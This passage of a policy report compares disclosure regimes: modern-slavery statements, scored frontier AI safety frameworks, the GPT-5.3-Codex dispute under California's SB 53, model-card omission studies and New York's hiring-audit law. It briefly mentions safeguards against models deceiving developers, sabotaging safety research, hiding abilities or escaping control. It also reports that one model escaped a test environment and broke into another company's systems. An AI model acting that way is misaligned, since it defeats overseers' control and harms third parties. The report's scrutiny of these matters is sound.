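The cuts could improve or worsen the text of the reports. Dyer and colleagues' results suggest that dropping topics that hardly apply to a company would remove more boilerplate than information. But a compulsory data point often requires a number, and replacing it with optional prose would let companies be vaguer. Comparing the same companies' reports under the long and short standards would show which effect is larger. That comparison will be harder if companies leave the system altogether, since those that keep reporting voluntarily are unlikely to be typical.

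### Modern-slavery statements in Britain and Australia

The UK's Modern Slavery Act of 2015 and Australia's Act of 2018 require large companies to publish a yearly statement about forced labour and similar abuses in their operations and supply chains. Australia's legislators had seen the British law's early results and wrote several parts of their own law differently.

| | UK Act of 2015 | Australian Act of 2018 |
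|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Businesses with turnover of at least £36 million | Entities with revenue of at least A$100 million |
| Topics | Six suggested, none compulsory | Compulsory list, including risks, actions taken and how the company judges their effectiveness |
| "We took no steps" | A lawful statement | No such option |
| Approval | Board approval and a director's signature | Approval by the governing body and a signature from one of its members |
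| Public register | Voluntary, since 2021 | Compulsory and run by the government |
| Penalties | No fines; the government may seek a court order | No fines; the minister may demand an explanation and name the company |

In Britain, many companies failed to file modern-slavery statements. An independent review for the government, led by Frank Field, Maria Miller and Elizabeth Butler-Sloss, estimated in 2019 that about 40 percent of the companies covered were not complying. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, a non-profit that had collected thousands of the statements, gave the same figure in 2021, after five years of reporting, and said the authorities had not obtained any court orders against companies for failing to report. The 40 percent is an estimate because the government had no public list of the companies that had to report. Outsiders face the same problem in working out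 which AI models exceed a computing threshold.

Australia's register made missing statements much easier to spot, but the statements were often incomplete. In *Paper Promises?* (2022), the Human Rights Law Centre and its partners read the first statements of 102 companies that bought from four high-risk sources: Chinese garment makers, Malaysian rubber-glove factories, Thai seafood producers and Australian farms. They judged that 77 percent had omitted at least one compulsory topic and that 52 percent had not identified obvious risks. For instance, a company that sold rubber gloves could write about its office suppliers without mentioning the widely reported use of forced labour in Malaysian glove factories.

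Later that year the same group published *Broken Promises*, a study of the second statements of 92 companies. The share that missed a compulsory topic had fallen to 66 percent, and the share that missed obvious risks to 43 percent. Practice or the publicity from the first study may explain part of the improvement. The researchers also found that 56 percent of the promises companies had made in their first statements remained unfulfilled.

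These companies all bought from places with known abuses, so their failure rates don't represent Australian business as a whole. The researchers were campaigning for a stronger law, but anyone can check their judgments against the published statements. Nobody seems to have scored British and Australian statements on the same scale, so we can't tell how much the compulsory topics helped. About two-thirds of this group still published incomplete statements in the second year, despite a compulsory list of topics, board approval and a public register.

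Australian companies file thousands of modern-slavery statements a year, and reading them manually is slow. AIMS.au, a dataset presented in 2025, contains 5,731 of these statements with labels on individual sentences. The labels show which sentences address each compulsory topic, so that researchers can train a model to distinguish concrete actions from vague claims. Regulators could use such a model to select statements for closer review. Companies could also run it on their drafts to learn which sentences it classifies as concrete.

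Even a perfect model would assess only the text of the statement. If a clothing company writes, "In May 2024 our auditors visited all 14 of our suppliers in Leicester and found no underpayment," the sentence scores well even if the auditors never went. *Broken Promises* came closer to the facts by comparing a company's promises with its account the following year, but the company wrote both. Finding out what happened requires talking to the workers or looking at the payroll.

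Both governments have been slow to strengthen the laws. The UK government announced in 2020 that it would make the reporting topics compulsory, but by the end of 2025 it had not changed the Act to do so. In Australia, an official review by John McMillan in 2023 found no hard evidence that the Act had yet made a meaningful difference to people in modern slavery. It made 30 recommendations, including fines and a duty to operate a system for finding and dealing with abuses. The government accepted most of them in late 2024, many only in principle, and had not introduced the fines by the end of 2025.

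### Which measures would work on AI filings

A boilerplate score requires many filers, and there are few frontier AI developers. If ten of them published frameworks, Lang and Stice-Lawrence's rule would count a phrase as boilerplate only if six, seven or eight of them used it. It would exclude a sentence that all ten had copied, because it classifies phrases that common as ordinary English. Incident reports and hiring-tool audits could eventually supply enough text for such scores. With only ten frameworks, a careful reader who lists every checkable claim would do better than a program.

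Comparing a document with its previous version works for a single company. California's SB 53 makes this easier by requiring a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version with a justification. But the edits studied in *Lazy Prices* were informative partly because shareholders sue listed companies that hide bad news. An AI developer with no public shareholders faces less of that pressure and might keep last year's reassuring sentence after the facts have changed. It also has no share price that researchers could later use to tell which edits mattered, so they would have to compare the edits with incidents or with outside tests of the models.

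SB 53's list of ten topics resembles the compulsory list in Australia's modern-slavery law more than the suggested topics in Britain's. A list makes omissions easy to see, but Australian companies often left topics out. Their failure rates are a poor forecast for AI developers, because the Australian law covers thousands of companies and has no fines, while California's covers a handful and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Developers who face a fine for an omission will probably write something under every heading, but what they write need not be specific.

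## Scored readings of frontier AI safety frameworks

Frontier AI frameworks are few enough that several groups have read all of them closely. The most detailed reading is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. It scores the frameworks of twelve companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one. Six other companies that made the same promise, including Mistral AI, had not published one.

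### How the scoring works

The team took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They fall into four areas: finding risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governance (who decides and who checks). Each criterion gets a score from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard). The team weights the criteria by importance, and the four areas count equally towards the total.

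On the criterion for outside audits, the scores followed the wording of each company's framework. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% for promising yearly external audits of its compliance. Anthropic scored 75% because it promised reviews about once a year but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". OpenAI scored 50% because it required outside checks of its security and safeguards, but not of whether it followed its framework. Google DeepMind scored 10% for saying only that it might involve outside experts.

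Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33%. The last column below gives the score a company would get if it copied its peers' best text on every criterion.

| Area | Median | Highest company | Best text combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
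| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The totals are low partly because the team deliberately chose a demanding standard. The gaps between the columns are more informative. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, which immature science can't explain, because banks and nuclear operators have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades. In risk analysis, even combining the best text from the frameworks yields a score of only 39%, and some of the vagueness there may honestly reflect the immaturity of the science.

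Almost all companies scored poorly on several items. Nine companies scored zero on looking for kinds of risk they had not already listed. No company reached 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. The median score was 6% for safeguards against a model escaping its developer's control. No company promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference.

One researcher gave the initial scores in three areas, and another gave them for governance. Two colleagues then reviewed everything, and the team revised the scores until few disagreements remained. Since the reviewers started from existing scores, their agreement doesn't show that people scoring independently would reach the same numbers. But the team published a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores, so readers can redo any of them.

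The weights matter too. Without governance, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by 33% to 29%, and G42 would fall from third place to fifth. (SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, as the paper discloses.)

A high score is also weak evidence that a promise is a good one. A company could earn full marks for a precise danger threshold that it had set too high for any model to reach. Companies outside the five leading developers earned the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria. Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 90% for promising to retest its models every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold. Leading developers could copy that promise, but it may be easy to make when a company's models are far from dangerous.

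All these scores are for documents published before 2026. Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, after the scoring closed, and SaferAI does not seem to have scored the 2026 versions.

### Why the rankings disagree

Stelling and colleagues scored Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. AI Lab Watch, a website that rates developers' safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, and the Future of Life Institute also rated Google DeepMind higher. Meta's framework contained more explicit commitments on some criteria, while the other two ratings also covered model reports and safety research.

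The Future of Life Institute published the latest edition of its index, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in July. Safety frameworks are only one of the six areas it covers, which also include current harms, governance and public messaging. This breadth suits an investor or a job applicant who wants an overall impression, but it also means a company with good research can do well despite a vague framework. An independent panel reviews the evidence, some of which is self-reported, including companies' answers to a survey. In the July 2025 edition, the best overall grade was Anthropic's C+.

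Sam Coggins and colleagues asked the narrower question of what OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's main safety framework, obliges it to do. They used affordance analysis, which sorts a document's provisions by whether they demand, request, encourage, discourage, refuse or merely allow an action. Their conclusion is the title of their 2025 paper, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. They found that the framework requested evaluation of only a small minority of known AI risks and allowed the chief executive to release models with very dangerous capabilities. This fits a line quoted by Stelling and colleagues that makes OpenAI's leadership responsible for "all final decisions, including accepting residual risks".

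This method identifies the worst conduct that would still comply with the framework. It doesn't predict what OpenAI will do. The finding about coverage is also less damning than it sounds, because the study compared a framework that addresses only severe risks with a catalogue of AI risks of every kind. The study also covers only one document, and the researchers used their own judgment to classify each provision.

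### Wording that weakens a promise

Many promises depend on undefined thresholds. Several companies wrote that they would act if a model gave "meaningful uplift" to an attacker, without explaining how much help is meaningful. Meta promised to reduce risk to "moderate levels". Like "appropriate safeguards", these phrases are too vague for any test result to contradict.

A defined threshold can still be too high. OpenAI counted harm as severe only if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. California's SB 53 sets a much lower threshold for catastrophic risk, at more than fifty deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*. An attack that killed 300 people would meet the law's threshold but not OpenAI's.

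Words such as "may" and "as appropriate" make a commitment optional. Stelling and colleagues compared successive 2025 versions of two companies' frameworks and found that several commitments had become weaker.

| Subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind: AI that speeds up AI research | "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
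| Google DeepMind: revising the safety case | "will be updated" | "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind: who oversees risk | Three named councils | "appropriate governance function" |
| xAI: telling law enforcement | Will notify "immediately" | "we may notify" |
| xAI: outside tests of safeguards | A commitment to hold them | No commitment |

Some companies also tie their standards to their competitors'. Under the scored version of Anthropic's policy, the company might lower its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without them, because Anthropic would then add little risk. OpenAI had a similar clause, and Google DeepMind added one in 2025. Meta's strictest threshold applied only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.

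These clauses can let risk rise step by step. Imagine two companies whose models both score 10 on a risk scale, and each allows itself to go 2 points above the other's latest release. After ten alternating releases, the newest model scores 30, though no single release added much to the existing risk. The companies can reasonably reply that if a careful developer holds to a fixed limit while a careless one ignores it, customers may switch to the careless one, and nobody is safer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, made a version of this argument in 2025. But a company could keep the exception and still be accountable for it by naming the rival model and publishing the comparison each time it lowered a safeguard.

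A company's right to amend its framework can weaken even a precise promise. A draft of xAI's framework set specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds, and the final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. SB 53 limits this freedom a little. Large developers must update their frameworks yearly and report major changes within 30 days, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A company could apparently still rewrite a threshold, release a model under the new one and publish its reasons a few weeks later.

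Google DeepMind's line that a safety case "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring" shows what a checkable version would need. With invented numbers, it could read:

"In the first week of each quarter, we will put the same 500 prohibited requests to every model on public release. If a model fully answers more than five, we will withdraw it within 72 hours and keep it withdrawn until it passes. Only the board's safety committee may grant an exception, and it will publish the exception and its reasons the same day."

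An auditor could check the date, the count, the withdrawal and the exception. The company still has discretion, but it has to use it in public. If the limit of five turned out to be bad, the company could change it and explain why. The drawback is that a single missed deadline could become a breach of the law.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

A month after SB 53 took effect, an ambiguous sentence led to the first public accusation that a company had broken the law. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ranks dangerous capabilities as High or Critical and attaches safeguards to each level. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treats the model as High in cybersecurity, a first for an OpenAI launch. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out because the model had passed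 the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking evaluations. It therefore applied its cyber safeguards as a precaution.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, then claimed OpenAI had broken SB 53, which obliges the company to follow its own framework. The group argued that the framework also required safeguards against the model itself, in case it deceived its developers, sabotaged safety research or hid its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place before the release.

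OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the text, and that the extra safeguards applied only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over long periods. The company believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the system card published with the model.

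So the two sides disagreed about a condition:

- Midas Project: if a model is High in cyber, it needs the extra safeguards.
- OpenAI: if a model is High in cyber and has long-range autonomy, it needs the extra safeguards.

Even on OpenAI's reading, someone has to decide whether the model has long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this. It relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts, including its internal Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so the company could not prove that the new one lacked long-range autonomy.

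OpenAI seems to have treated uncertainty differently in the two areas. It applied safeguards for cybersecurity because it could not rule out the dangerous capability, but went without them for autonomy because its substitute tests had not demonstrated the capability. There may be a good reason for the difference, such as the model scoring very poorly on the autonomy tests. The difference would have been easier to judge if the framework had stated whether to apply safeguards when a capability is uncertain.

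Critics disputed that the text was unclear. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that it didn't look ambiguous to him. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the apparent violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 only requires a company to follow and be honest about a plan that it chooses itself and may change as needed.

The California Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing state law but could not confirm or deny any investigation. No official finding appears to be public.

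Until January 2026, OpenAI's framework was a voluntary promise. Under SB 53, the meaning of one condition in it could now decide whether the company owes a fine. Ambiguity helps the company, because SB 53 has no rule that an unclear framework should be read against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with contracts. The law also exempts statements about compliance that a company made reasonably and in good faith. A company with a vague framework can nearly always find a reasonable reading under which it complied. It can publish that reading in a system card on release day, probably without the justification it would have to give for an amendment.

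### Do binding promises shrink?

If a company can be penalized for breaking a promise, its lawyers will know that the easiest way to limit that risk is to promise less. The disclosure-cost theory also predicts this response.

Anthropic provides the closest thing to direct evidence. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. It said the voluntary policy would describe what it thought best practice should be, even where that went beyond or differed from the law. Stelling and colleagues scored the voluntary policy because they considered it more comprehensive than the compliance framework, which is the document the state can most easily enforce.

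The split may be better than the alternative, because if every ambitious sentence carried legal risk, Anthropic might have deleted them instead of keeping them in a second document. But readers now have to know which document they are reading, because breaking the voluntary policy may not break the law.

Anthropic also rewrote its voluntary policy in February 2026. Version 3 dropped the company's commitment to pause development unilaterally if it could not make its models safe enough. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic mainly argued that pausing alone would leave the frontier to less careful developers. The new version also added regular risk reports and a public safety roadmap. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with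 explaining the change at length, which Google DeepMind and xAI had not clearly done for changes to their own policies.

SB 53, which had been in force for less than two months, doesn't explain well why Anthropic deleted the pause commitment. Anthropic had already moved its legal obligations into the compliance framework, so it had little need to change the other document to avoid a fine. Its stated reason, competition, would have applied without any law.

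The dates of other companies' changes don't fit any better. xAI weakened its framework in August 2025, before California had enacted SB 53. OpenAI's 2025 framework lacked the early version's workstream for identifying new categories of risk. Companies may have been preparing for laws they saw coming, and the European Union's duties for such models began in August 2025. But competition was also growing, and models were approaching thresholds that had once seemed distant. Some of the old promises may also have been badly designed. Google DeepMind's later version was less precise, yet the company was the only one of the twelve to cover all four main risk areas that the scorers looked for.

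OpenAI also designed its Frontier Governance Framework to match the requirements of California, New York and Illinois, and released it on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. This shows that laws influence what companies write, but not whether OpenAI promises less in the framework than it otherwise would have.

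A researcher could test whether the law makes companies cautious by comparing each company's legally required framework with its voluntary policy, sentence by sentence. If it does, the numbers and deadlines missing from the required framework should be mainly those that a prosecutor could use. Changes at companies not covered by the state laws would show how much policies softened without that legal pressure. Because there are only a handful of developers, even a careful comparison would leave some doubt.

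Companies sometimes support legal duties, which are easier to accept than voluntary promises because they also bind competitors. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI asked the state to expand SB 53, for example by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI was also under pressure to respond because one of its models had recently escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. ARI, an advocacy group, argues that developers "backslid on safety" over the past year and should not write the rules that bind them.

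### How much detail to require

In a November 2026 Carnegie report, Singer, Bateman, Ziosi and others say California must decide early how detailed frameworks should be, which companies to cover and how to sort incident reports. They warn that these choices will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. The report's summary doesn't set a length or a list of required numbers, but its "trust but verify" approach suggests that a framework is too vague if an official with access to the company's records couldn't tell whether the company had followed it.

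By that standard, the most useful details are which result triggers action, what that action is, when it is due and who can grant an exception. The Preparedness Framework is detailed, but the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute still arose because one condition was unclear. Asking companies for longer documents would not have prevented it.

The Carnegie advice may have some practical influence. One of its writers now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' filings. Another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

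Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that on 18 November 2026 Governor Newsom published recommendations that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards and require independent testing. If the legislature agreed, a developer could no longer lower its minimum duties by editing its own framework. The state would have to write the thresholds, including those for risk analysis, where the best ideas from all twelve companies combined scored only 39%.

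## Counts of what model cards and system cards leave out

Readers depend on the model card or system card, rather than the company's framework, to learn what a company found when it tested a particular model. Researchers have counted omissions in samples ranging from 32,000 short cards to three long reports.

### The two-page card

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a one- to two-page record with each model. The record would have nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations and caveats.

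"Model Cards for Model Reporting" mainly recommends reporting results by group, and by combinations such as sex and skin type. A face-recognition system that makes 50 errors on 1,000 photographs is 95% accurate overall. If 30 of those errors are on the 100 photographs of darker-skinned women, its error rate for that group is 30%, which the overall figure does not show.

When Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, they accepted that developers might be unable to describe their training data, and they did not expect companies to reveal proprietary techniques.

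In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) studied model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. On 1 October 2022, the site hosted 74,970 models. Only 32,111 (43%) had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. To count what the cards included, the team used a program that detected each section by its keywords.

| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded |
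|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

The program found results in only 27% of the evaluation sections, or about 4% of all cards, though it probably missed some. The share of cards with a training section was rising, while the shares with evaluation and limitations sections were falling.

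Cards for the most popular models were more complete but also had more stock disclaimers. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89% of the limitations sections had a disclaimer, compared with 12% across all cards. One example was "not intended for production", which a developer could write about almost any model.

Disclosure looks much better in a later count. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) scored 100 Hugging Face cards and found evaluation metrics in more than 90% of them, although over 80% had nothing on interpretability (how the model arrives at its output). The sample was small and the scoring differed from the earlier study's, so the two studies don't show that cards improved.

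Liang and colleagues also tested whether model cards attract users. A Hugging Face employee on the team wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models with little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The team added the cards in two batches in November 2022 and compared the models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models.

In the batch of 16 models, downloads rose by 29%, with a 95% confidence interval from 11% to 48%. In the batch of 26 they rose by 2.2%, about the same as the comparison models' 2.4%. Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving masked an effect in the larger batch. But the smaller batch's cards went up only a week later, so its three weeks also included Thanksgiving, as did the comparison models'. Cards may well attract users, but this experiment is too small to establish that. Downloads also don't measure whether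 anyone read about a model's limitations.

### The Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives companies one point for each of 100 pieces of information they disclose about their flagship model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies. Their average was 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. Exame was still reporting this edition in October 2026, in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos*.

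The fall from 58 to 41 is hard to interpret because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Wan and colleagues made several of the others stricter. A company could once earn a point for a description as broad as "text generation", but now it must list the capabilities it specifically trained for. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* mentions the new criteria, but its title does not reflect them.

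Fewer companies also cooperated. In 2024, 14 companies filled in a report for the Index, and these reports contained new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025 only seven did so, and the team searched public documents for the other six. A company that stops filling in the report can therefore lose points without removing any published information. Mistral, which stopped, fell by 37 points, the largest drop. Stopping can't explain Meta's 29-point drop, because Meta took part in both years.

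At least some of the decline is real, because AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

Companies were least open about what went into their models and what happened after release. They earned 15% of the available points on the size and content of training data, 26% on computing power and 25% on usage, against 69% on acceptable-use policies. Their disclosures about testing were uneven:

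| Disclosure | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Evidence of how well safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts to repeat the capability tests | 2 |
| Code and prompts to repeat the risk tests | 1 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

Overlap matters because a model that has already seen the answers will score well without having the skill.

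The gap between 12 and 4 looks like selective reporting. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability results help sell a model, while risk results could help someone sue over it. This fits the disclosure-cost theory, although some companies may never have run the tests, a caveat that also applies to the AI Safety Index.

IBM scored 95, including every point for data and computing power, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none of those points. Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency is largely a company's own choice. But IBM may have had less to protect. It estimated that its model cost about $10 million, and the companies whose models probably used the most computing power disclosed the least about it. Still, IBM named its data sources, which puts any developer at risk of copyright lawsuits.

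### AI agents

A model card may reveal little about a product built on the model. An AI agent, for example, gives the model tools, such as a web browser or access to a user's files, and carries out long tasks with little supervision. A model that gives safe answers in a chat window could still delete the wrong files when it runs as an agent.

*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) found that developers provided ample information about what their agents could do but limited information about safety. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 widely used agents under six headings, and most of the developers again shared little under two of them, evaluation and safety.

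### Scores without the test conditions

A published score is of limited use if readers don't know how the developer obtained it. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 102,000 published results from 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template.

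Outsiders rarely checked the scores. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations had reported scores for the same pair, the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. Some of the differences may come from undisclosed settings.

Where both a developer and an outsider had reported a result, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the settings and the developers' contained none. The developers' figure may be too low, because the data come from a community database whose contributors may not have copied every setting that a developer published.

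*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most useful standard so far for frontier models, a checklist developed with advice from 23 experts. It covers benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Some of the 28 items are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, all written before it existed. OpenAI's report on o3 fully or partly met 11 of 20 applicable items for its best-described test. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 fully or partly met no more than 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro no more than 5 of 19.

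Seven of the items were not met by any report. For example, no report included a sample question or stated what result would have proved the company's conclusion wrong. Each of the other 16 items was at least partly met by at least one report, so companies could improve a great deal by copying one another.

These three reports were among the most detailed available, so the typical report was probably worse. Reed and colleagues had all helped write STREAM, and some scores required judgment. Two of them scored most tests independently, and they sent the results to the companies for comment.

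An omission can change what a result seems to mean. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which made it look like a modest improvement. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. (On the virology test the experts had taken a harder version, so that comparison flatters the model.)

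### One virology score, item by item

OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks a model to find faults in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's earlier model, o1, had the same score, so a reader would naturally conclude that o3 was no better at this task. Reed and colleagues' assessment lets us list what information that reader needed and what the report supplied.

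| What a reader needs | What OpenAI's report supplied |
|---|---|
| The form of the questions | Multiple choice, with one answer to select |
| How this differs from the standard version | No explanation |
| How human experts scored | A human baseline |
| The margin of error | No confidence interval |
| A sample question and answer | None |
| How the testers prompted the model, and with what tools | Incomplete details |
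| What result would overturn the conclusion | No concrete condition |

The question format mattered most. SecureBio, which designed the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. When SecureBio ran that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Scores on the easier version had probably reached a ceiling that hid the improvement. SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI could not have cited it, but OpenAI could have warned that the easier format might hide progress.

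The same approach works for the GPT-5.3-Codex system card of February 2026, since McCaslin and colleagues expect STREAM to extend easily to other risks. OpenAI judged that the model lacked long-range autonomy, the condition at the centre of its dispute with the Midas Project. To assess that claim, a reader needs to know:

- what score would count as long-range autonomy
- how long the test tasks would take a skilled person
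- whether the testers gave the model enough time and suitable tools
- how much the scores varied between attempts

OpenAI had no definitive way to measure autonomy, so the first item was missing, and the other three would not settle the question without it. The card was more useful on cybersecurity, where OpenAI explained what passing its hacking tests meant.

### Late and missing reports

Some reports have appeared weeks after people began using the model. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published the first model card in mid-April. The fuller report that Reed and colleagues scored is dated 27 June. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published its model card six weeks later, on 20 August.

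OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. That may have been reasonable, but OpenAI itself decided that the model was exempt.

All three cases came before California's SB 53, which requires covered developers to publish a transparency report by the time they release a model. The law should make late reports from these developers rarer, but a company could still meet the deadline with a thin report and add the useful details later, or argue that a new version is not different enough to need a report.

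Since August 2025, the European Union has required a separate public summary of the data used to train new general-purpose models. Older models have until August 2027. Under the official template, large developers are asked to list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. A list of domains is much easier to check than a phrase such as "publicly available data". The latest Transparency Index scored models that companies had chosen as their flagships by May 2025, before this requirement began, so its low scores for training data don't measure the quality of the summaries, but they do provide a baseline for the next edition.

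### Reasons for leaving things out

The risk of misuse is the strongest reason for keeping details of dangerous-capability tests secret. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publish that body's statement in the report. Reed and colleagues counted an omission as acceptable if a company had done this.

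Developers worry that published test questions will end up in training data and spoil the test. That is a good reason to keep most questions private, but publishing one would do little harm. Anthropic's Opus 4 report described a private set of 33 "bioweapons knowledge questions" without giving an example, so readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure.

Security is a weaker excuse for omissions than it may seem. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google cite it for some of theirs, yet both disclosed enough about how they protect their model weights from theft to earn the Index's point for that topic.

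Companies probably withhold details about computing power largely because of competition, and details about data largely because of copyright lawsuits. Tight release schedules also contribute, because they often limit the time for testing models and writing reports. Of the companies that declined to take part in the 2025 Index, one said its team was too busy, and another argued that this kind of transparency did not suit a company selling to businesses, although the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses.

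### Complete cards can still be poor

A checklist score measures how fully a company describes a test, and McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM does not assess the test's quality. A developer could get full marks for thoroughly describing a weak test, such as a ten-question quiz on school chemistry. An excellent test could also score poorly if the company reports it in one line.

Longer reports aren't necessarily more complete. Anthropic's report covering Claude Opus 4 ran to about 120 pages, yet none of its chemical or biological benchmarks met even half of the applicable STREAM items. In a card of several hundred pages, a reader may find a reassuring score in the summary and never reach the conditions that explain it. Reuel and colleagues propose linking each headline score to the exact test behind it. In their example, GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH", reported by an outside organisation,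 comes from one part of a smaller version of that benchmark.

Templates, such as the three-page one that comes with STREAM, make gaps easy to see. They also encourage uniform text, though that is not always a problem. Of the 639 environmental sections that Liang and colleagues found on Hugging Face, 542 had the standard wording of automatic model-building tools. Because those tools track emissions, the identical sentences could still include a different measurement for each model. Templates probably work best when the blank is for a number or a name, such as the number of test questions or the exact model version, because a developer can fill a paragraph on limitations with the same disclaimer every time.

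## Field checks of bias audits and algorithmic impact assessments

New York City's Local Law 144 gives employers a mostly numerical template for reporting bias audits of hiring tools, which leaves little room for stock phrases. Researchers and state auditors who checked what employers posted found very few audits, and those audits often didn't show how the employer's own applicants had fared.

### How Local Law 144 works

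The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to score, rank, sort or recommend job applicants, or employees up for promotion. The software must also carry enough weight in the decision. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), that means the employer does at least one of three things:

- relies on the software's output alone
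- gives the output more weight than any other single criterion
- uses the output to overrule other evidence, including a person's judgment

Suppose an employer combines a software score with a work sample and an interview, using weights that nobody outside the company can see. The law applies if the score counts for 40% and the other two for 30% each, but not if each counts for a third, unless the score can override the rest.

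A covered employer needs a bias audit from the past year. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor, or have helped to build, sell or use the tool. The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, for seven racial and ethnic groups, and for the 14 combinations of the two, then divides each group's rate by that of the most-selected group to get its impact ratio. If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median.

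The employer must post a summary of the audit on the jobs section of its website. The summary gives the audit's date, the source of the data, each group's number of applicants, rates and ratios, and the number of applicants whose sex or race was unknown. The employer must also post the date it began using the tool.

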